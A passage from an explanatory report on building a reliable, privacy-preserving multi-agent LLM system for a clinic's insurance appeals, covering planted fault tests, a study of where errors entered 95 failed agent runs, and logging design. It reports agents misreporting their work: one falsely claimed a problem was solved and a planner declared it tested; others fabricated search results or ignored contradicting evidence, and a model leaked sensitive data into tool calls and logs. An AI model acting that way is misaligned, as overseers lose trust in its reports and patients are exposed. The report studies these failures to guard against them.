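In the paper's test, this method found the faulty agent 77% of the time, versus 43% when the researchers compared the agents' outputs without the subtraction. However, they had made the faulty agent return an obvious placeholder instead of an answer, and a plausible wrong number is harder to notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values.

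The clinic could start with these faults:

| Planted fault | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The extraction returns 15 months of methotrexate instead of 5 | Which check catches it, and whether the letter repeats it |
| The policy folder contains last year's policy | Whether the letter cites a withdrawn rule |
| The local model stops during a private subtask | Whether anything leaves the computer |
| A provider's reply never arrives | Which company receives the retry, and whether it contains more than the original request |
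| The confirmation that the letter was sent gets lost | How many letters the insurer receives |

Agents often fail the last test because a missing confirmation looks the same to them as a failed action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a benchmark in which giving every action a unique number, so that the recipient could recognise a repeat, reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

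Planted faults test for problems that the clinic has thought of. To understand other problems, someone has to trace real failures to their origin. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from November 2026, did this for 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. CaptainAgent accounted for 59 of the runs and Magentic-One for 29. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Most of the tasks were questions that required research, and some involved programming.

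Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it. The researchers have not yet measured how well these records agree with human ones. As a partial check, they took 88 of the runs and compared the step where Claude said the error entered with the decisive mistake that people had marked. The two were within one step in 59% of cases, and where they differed, Claude had usually chosen an earlier step.

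Errors typically began early, 18% of the way through a run. In 34 runs the error began while an agent was carrying out an action, in 24 during planning and in 13 when the group first received its task. The most common error, at 42%, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as the result of a search the agent never ran.

An error passed through a median of five recorded hops between its origin and the visible failure. A hop is a point where an agent reused the wrong information or passed it on, and several ordinary steps may lie between two hops. Errors usually began as a false belief in one agent's notes, continued in a message to another agent and ended in an action. Someone who examined only the last hop would often blame the wrong agent.

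In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run that the study describes separately, an agent couldn't operate the window it was supposed to test, but still reported that the problem was solved, adding that its output was "just an example". The planning agent ignored this remark and declared the solution tested.

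Detection didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information, because the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it. For instance, an orchestrator might notice that its group was repeating the same steps, then assign different steps based on the same belief. In 56 runs, even restoring an earlier saved state would not have worked, because the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

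The study found that no response succeeded, but it included only failed runs. An agent that fully repaired its error would usually have completed the task, so its run would not have been in the sample. The researchers did find errors that agents had repaired before a different error caused the failure. The study is therefore good evidence about why failed repairs fail, but it can't show how often repairs succeed.

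In 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs in the original collection, the orchestrator crashed because the provider's content filter rejected a request, not because of the agents' reasoning. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The people who labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25. This result comes from a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. A medical request could also trigger a filter, and the clinic's program should then stop without producing a letter.

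### What the log has to contain

Tracing an error across five hops requires a log that connects each result to the material it came from. For every event, the clinic's log should contain:

- an event number, the time, and the model or program version with its settings;
- the exact input and output, and the numbers of the earlier events that supplied the input;
- the document, version and page behind each fact, with any doubt expressed in the source;
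- each check, the evidence it used and its result;
- retries, crashes, time limits and anything the surrounding program wrote itself;
- each action outside the computer, who approved it and whether the recipient confirmed it.

With these links, a staff member who finds "15 months" in a letter can trace the figure back to the page where it is 5. A claim that someone has tested or checked something should link to the event where they did so.

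Such a log stores private data, including the original facts, the rewritten requests and everything each provider received, so a thief who copied it would learn more than any single provider does. Models' written reasoning adds to this risk. In a smaller test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put sensitive data into calls to outside tools in 74% of scenarios and into its logs in 85%.

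The log should therefore stay on the clinic's computer, encrypted and separate from the table that links the placeholders to the real details. Many programs send error reports to an online monitoring service by default, and the clinic has to switch this off. The clinic also can't copy the tracing study's method by giving a real log to a cloud model. Staff or a local model can trace the failure, or the clinic can reproduce it with an invented patient and send that log instead.

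The clinic can delete the text of a log once the appeal and any dispute are over, and keep only event numbers, links, check results and hashes. An ordinary hash of a birth date protects very little, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and a computer can try them all. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, avoids this if the clinic stores the key elsewhere. After the clinic deletes the text, nobody can fully trace an error found later. The clinic can keep full logs from invented appeals for as long as they are useful.

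### The clinic's system in one table

The table brings together the choices from the earlier stages. All its percentages come from the clinic's assumed numbers, and the figure for checks also assumes that staff make no mistakes. The last row describes asking three providers, instead of one, whether the policy covers etanercept for a patient harmed by methotrexate. This change would make the system more reliable but would also disclose more.

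| Part of the system | The clinic's choice | Effect on reliability | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Extract the history locally, in short pieces | Small models answer narrow questions better than broad ones | Nothing from this step |
| Providers | Connect directly to approved companies, with storage and streaming off where possible | No automatic switch when a provider fails | Each request goes to one company, with no gateway in between |
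| Routing | Send a request only if the expected gain exceeds the fee and the disclosure price, and never send the raw file | The draft is right 95% of the time instead of 70% | Only the facts that the argument needs |
| Rewriting | Use placeholders for identifiers, remove the divorce, and keep the diagnosis, drugs and liver damage | The draft may suffer if the rewriter removes too much | A dispute with an insurer, and a combination of facts that may be rare |
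| Checks | Compare quotations and numbers with the file, and give rejected steps to staff | All four steps are right in 96.1% of appeals instead of 81.5% | Nothing more, because the checks run at the clinic |
| Human help | Give the translator only the hospital letter and the draft translation | A person can catch errors that the models share | One person sees the diagnosis and drugs, but not the name |
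| Possible change | Ask three providers about the policy rule and take the majority answer | The answer is right 92.9% of the time instead of 90% | Three companies receive the patient's medical facts instead of one |
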